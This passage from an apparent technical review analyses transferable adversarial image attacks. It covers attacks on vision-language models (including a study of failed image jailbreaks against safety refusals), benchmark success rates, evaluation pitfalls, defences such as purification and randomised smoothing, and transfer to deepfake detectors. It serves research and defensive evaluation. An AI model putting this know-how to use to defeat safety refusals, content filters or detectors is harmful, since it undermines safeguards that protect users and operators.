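An attacker can also compute gradients through a whole vision-language model, including the part that writes the text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2025) reports failed attempts to make images that would defeat safety refusals across several such models. A perturbation computed through the language model may exploit how that particular model turns features into words. Attacks on encoders avoid this risk and only need to change what the image appears to show, not force particular wording.

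Encoder attacks also weaken quickly with a smaller perturbation budget. When the budget was reduced from 16 to 8 on the 0–255 scale, O-Attack's average on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%, and M-Attack's fell from 39.7% to 12.2%. O-Attack's score on Kimi K2.5 fell from 79.7% to 25%. The results at the smaller budget appear to come from only 100 pairs.

Some victim models are harder to fool even at the full budget. O-Attack succeeded 49.2% of the time on ByteDance's Seed 2.0, compared with 95.5% on LLaVA, and no earlier attack exceeded 23.4% on Seed 2.0. An image that fools most models can still fail completely on one. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the target was a marina and nearly every victim described boats, but Gemma 3 described a busy street with buses and Chinese signs.

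Running the attack for longer doesn't fix these failures. IAU-FOA's average rose from 69.5% after 100 steps to 85.5% after 300, then fell to 82.5% after 400 and recovered only to 84.5% after 500.

Processing the image before the victim model receives it lowers the success rate but doesn't stop the attack. On the 100-pair test, IAU-FOA succeeded 85.5% of the time without a defence and 80.3% when the image was saved as a JPEG at quality 75. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced the rate to 60.5%, and DISCO, a network trained to remove perturbations, reduced it to 58.7%. Increasing the victim model's reasoning effort didn't reliably lower the success rate. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

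## How targeted transfer is tested and what defences change

Targeted success rates depend on the surrogate, the victims, the images, the number of iterations and the choice of target classes, and papers differ on most of these. Wang and colleagues held them largely constant in their 2026 benchmark. They sort more than a hundred attacks into six categories, based on whether an attack changes the gradient update, the input, the loss or the surrogate, combines several surrogates, or trains a generator. The targeted part of the benchmark covers only 25 attacks, 14 of them designed specifically for targeted use, and uses 300 iterations and the usual perturbation budget of 16.

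### The benchmark's targeted results

The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for eleven of these attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The first column averages three convolutional victims (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), and the second averages four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

| Attack | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
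| L2T | 82.8 | 73.7 | 41.5 |
| M3D | 76.0 | 51.3 | 32.5 |
| SASD-WS | 76.0 | 38.0 | 18.3 |
| *Everywhere Attack* | 60.5 | 49.1 | 23.0 |
| CFM | 54.7 | 42.4 | 21.6 |
| TTP | 52.3 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| ODI | 24.7 | 19.8 | 5.4 |
| Logit | 19.6 | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| FFT | 10.7 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Poincaré plus triplet | 6.7 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Self-universality | 5.3 | 5.4 | 0.9 |

L2T has by far the highest success rate on the transformers. SASD-WS retrains the surrogate so that its loss changes more gradually around each image. It ties with M3D on convolutional victims, but its success rate is half as high on transformers. ViT is the hardest of the seven victims for every attack in the table. Visformer, which includes some convolutional design features, is always the easiest transformer, and L2T's 93.6% success rate on it is higher than on any convolutional victim. The average success rate on transformers therefore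 depends heavily on which ones a paper tests.

Several later methods do worse than earlier ones. Self-universality does far worse than ODI, which came before it. FFT, which adjusts a finished adversarial example in a middle layer of the surrogate, does worse than the older logit attack. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that FFT and the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss improve on logit-based objectives, and that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on logits. Among the targeted attacks in their table, only CFM attacks intermediate features and beats the attacks on logits.

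The logit attack's figures are doubtful, however. It produced the target class for only 57.2% of images on ResNet-50, the surrogate that supplied its gradients, whereas the Poincaré-plus-triplet attack did so for all of them. Such a low rate on the surrogate probably means there was a problem with the attack's settings. In the paper that introduced it, the logit attack reached 62.7% on VGG-16 using a ResNet-50 surrogate, compared with 22.8% here.

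Including the surrogates in the benchmark's averages affects ensembles most. The plain ensemble's average targeted success rate is 26.2%, and all but 0.2 points of that come from the four convolutional networks, which are apparently its surrogates. On the four transformers, its targeted success rate averages 0.6%, although its untargeted images fooled the same models 54% of the time.

Untargeted rankings don't predict targeted ones either. BFA, which suppresses the surrogate's most model-specific features, had the best untargeted average among attacks with modified losses, but its targeted success rate averaged 3.7% across the seven victim models. Disrupting the features that support the original label probably does little to favour any particular new label.

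### Unequal comparisons

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022), by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, compared 23 attacks and found that many published rankings came from unequal settings. Several methods average the gradient over many altered copies of the image at each step, but their papers compared them with versions of DI that used only one. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), an extended version of the study, reports results for untargeted transfer from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50. VT, which adds random noise to 20 copies, succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for DI with one copy and 76.5% for DI with 20. The paper concludes that DI, the earliest of the five methods in its category, beats the other four when all use the same number of copies.

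Nearly all of that study covers untargeted attacks, and its one targeted comparison is between momentum methods. With ordinary momentum, targeted success never exceeded 3% and eventually fell with more iterations. A variant that computes each gradient at a point slightly further along the previous gradient reached 9.4% on average. The study did not test whether DI would also beat its successors in targeted attacks when each method uses the same number of copies.

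The 2026 benchmark has the same problem. It fixes the number of steps, but each step of *Everywhere Attack* takes about ten times as much work as a step of the plain logit attack. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* and recommended comparing transfer attacks at equal running time, because an attacker cares how long an attack takes, not how many iterations it runs. In their tests, some of the faster attacks succeeded more often at equal time because they could run more iterations.

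Suya and colleagues also classify attacks by the attacker's access to queries, the detail of the victim's answers, and the quality and quantity of other data. They found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had less of these resources. The comparison that puts M3D ahead of the logit attack is partly of this kind, because only M3D needs labelled training photographs.

A common budget doesn't make perturbations equally visible. One widely used measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends on the mean squared change (MSE) on the 0–255 scale:

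PSNR = 10 log₁₀( 255² / MSE )

Two perturbations can satisfy the same budget of 16 and still differ in visibility. Moving every pixel value by 16 gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.0 decibels, while moving every value by 8 gives 30.1, and a higher ratio means a fainter perturbation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used this ratio and four other measures, and found that almost all the attacks were more visible than plain PGD at the same budget.

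Some papers therefore plot success against visibility at many budgets. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) does this for budgets from 2 to 32, comparing existing attacks with its own versions of them, modified to be less visible. The modified versions offered a better trade-off with both surrogates tested, a ResNet-50 and a ViT, but the gain was smaller with the ViT.

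### What defences do to a transferred perturbation

The benchmark includes five defended victim models: one that is adversarially trained, one that uses randomised smoothing, and three that clean the image first. Most targeted attacks almost never produce the chosen label on four of the five.

Adversarial training changes the victim and leaves the image alone. It chooses weights θ to

minimise E[ max_δ loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

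with δ inside a training budget. The trained network relies less on the brittle features that a perturbation from an ordinary surrogate mostly exploits. Apart from one suspect set of results, discussed below, no targeted attack in the benchmark exceeded 0.3% on this victim.

Untargeted success rates against adversarially trained victims need to be compared with the victims' error rates on unaltered images. In tests by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network misclassified 22.2% of unaltered images and 22.1% after PGD, so the attack did not increase errors. With an adversarially trained surrogate, the rate rose to 62.0%. Their benchmark has no targeted results for such surrogates, but Springer and colleagues found that they substantially improve targeted transfer to adversarially trained victims. Awad and colleagues warn that wider use of adversarial training could make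 effective surrogates easy for attackers to obtain.

Input purification tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the image. HGD, a denoising network, learns to restore the features that the classifier would have computed from the clean photograph. NRP learns to undo perturbations that distort a network's features. DiffPure mixes the image with random noise n,

x_noisy = √a · x' + √(1 − a) · n

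where a is between 0 and 1, and then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, to remove the noise. The noise hides fine detail first, so the reconstruction tends to lose a faint, fine-grained perturbation but keep a broad pattern. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that DiffPure is vulnerable to transfer attacks whose perturbations contain recognisable patterns.

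The table below shows, in percentages, how differently these defences affect the two goals for TTP, the targeted generator. The first two columns come from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues and the last from Wang and colleagues. Both studies used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, but they used different photographs and probably different adversarially trained networks.

| Defence | Errors on unaltered photographs | Errors after TTP | Target class after TTP |
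|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 2.0 | 95.4 | 57.8 |
| NRP | 9.8 | 36.2 | 1.8 |
| DiffPure | 8.3 | 37.4 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial training | 22.2 | 25.3 | 0.2 |

HGD gives almost no protection against targeted or untargeted attacks. L2T reached the target class more often on HGD (86.8%) than on undefended convolutional models on average. With NRP or DiffPure, images are rarely classified as the target class, but more than a third are still misclassified. A purifier can defeat a targeted attack by weakening the target class's features just enough for another class to score higher, and that class need not be the correct one.

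How well a purifier works also depends on the attack. NRP's untargeted error rate ranged from 2.0% to 93.3% across the 23 attacks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a defence can overfit to perturbations like those used to develop it.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label:

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + n) = c ), where n has standard deviation σ

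A transferred perturbation has to keep working under random noise to win this vote. The method also comes with a guarantee. If the leading class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. The usual transfer budget allows an L2 change of about 24, nearly forty times as large, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The low measured rates, at most 0.4% apart from the same suspect results, are purely an experimental finding. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, point out that guarantees of this kind also make each prediction expensive and can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

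The suspect results are those for OPS, an attack that adds random variation to both the image transformations and the perturbation. The benchmark lists its targeted rates as 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, 36.3% on randomised smoothing and 39.1% on DiffPure, but only 19.7% on an undefended VGG-16. The rates on the three defences are close to the untargeted rates of SSM, another attack in the benchmark, which are 46.0%, 36.5% and 35.0%. The OPS figures may therefore count every misclassification as a success, as the benchmark's printed formula does. The 18.1% rate on NRP for SVRE, an ensemble method, also stands out because its rate on ResNet-50 was only 9.2%.

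Many of the strongest attacks on defences have been measured only in untargeted form. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images. Its untargeted attacks caused errors 70.8% of the time on the adversarially trained network, 85.7% on randomised smoothing and 75.3% on DiffPure. Most attacks in the benchmark cause far fewer errors on these defences. Wang and colleagues did not test a targeted version of DRA, so the near-zero targeted rates come from tests that left out one of the most promising surrogates.

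### Sixty deepfake detectors

Most of the benchmark's attacks use a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured how much the choice of surrogate matters when attacking detectors that classify face images as authentic or manipulated. With only two classes, any misclassification produces the attacker's target class, so the untargeted and targeted goals coincide.

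The experiment used 60 detectors, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the sets each contained one kind of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four. Each detector served as the surrogate for attacks on the other 59, giving 3,540 surrogate–victim pairs per attack. The attacks altered 2,000 manipulated images, within a perturbation budget of 8, to make them pass as authentic. A transfer counted as a success only if the victim had correctly flagged the image before the attack.

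The first attack, AutoAttack, runs several standard attacks in turn. The second, CW-EOT, combines the Carlini–Wagner margin with averaging over small rotations, shifts, scale changes and noise. Both averaged more than 99% success on the surrogate, but on other detectors AutoAttack averaged 7.2% and CW-EOT 19.5%. So transfer can be poor even when the attacker doesn't have to hit one label among 1,000, although the smaller budget also makes these attacks harder than the usual ImageNet test.

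The next table shows how many percentage points higher the transfer rate was when the surrogate and victim shared one property. Each comparison used surrogate-victim pairs that were matched on their other properties.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

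Sharing the victim's exact design matters most for AutoAttack, while sharing its pretraining and training data matters most for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different similarities between networks, though they didn't measure gradients or features directly. ImageNet tests may therefore overstate transfer to a company's model trained on private data, because the surrogate and victim in those tests have usually learned from the same photographs.

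Averages over surrogates hide how vulnerable a victim is to the most effective one. Mamede and colleagues therefore also counted an image as a success if either attack, run on any eligible surrogate, produced a version that fooled the victim. With all 59 surrogates eligible, this happened for 96.4% of images on average. When they excluded every surrogate that shared the victim's design or had trained on all of the victim's kinds of manipulation, the rate was still 64.5%.

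Each of the remaining surrogates could still have been weak on its own. A victim trained on one kind of manipulation had 30 eligible surrogates, and two attacks on each give 60 attempts per image. Even 30 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance, would produce at least one success 79% of the time. An attacker would need the victim's outputs to learn which version worked, so these rates are upper limits for a true transfer attack. They come from undefended detectors, each trained only once, and could change with another training run.

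### What a low transfer rate tells a defender

A low targeted success rate is evidence that an attacker who uses the same method, surrogate and budget, and tries once per image, will rarely get the label they want. Even if an attack fails on all 1,000 test images, its true success rate could be about 0.3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. With 100 images, the limit is about 3%.

The low targeted rate is little evidence that the victim's answers are correct. DiffPure gave TTP's chosen label for 1.5% of images in one study and misclassified 37.4% in another. A content filter fails whenever it gives a banned image any harmless label, so its owner needs the untargeted rate. The targeted rate matters more when one particular wrong answer does the damage, as when a face-recognition system accepts an intruder as a specific employee. Even then, an attacker who can choose among several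 employees may pick one whom the system already scores as similar to the intruder, and targets that the model ranks highly are much easier to reach.

Testing many attacks on one surrogate adds less evidence than the number of attacks suggests, because they may all fail for the same reason. The near-zero results against adversarially trained victims come mostly from ordinary surrogates, and testing more ordinary surrogates would not show how well attacks would transfer from a robust one.

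A low transfer rate also doesn't protect a victim model that answers queries. Chistyakova and Pautov train a small surrogate on about 300 images near the one they want to attack, using the victim's labels. If the resulting adversarial example fails, they add it to the training set with the victim's answer, narrow the search area and train again. They prove that this finds a misclassified image within a fixed number of rounds, assuming, among other things, that the surrogate can match the victim on all the training images.

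A defender knows the victim's design, pretraining and data, so they can run a more demanding test than an outside attacker can. They can build surrogates that share each of these, add adversarially trained ones, and report the highest targeted and untargeted success rates alongside the averages. If attacks from those surrogates also fail, that is much stronger evidence of robustness than the failure of attacks from one unrelated ResNet-50.
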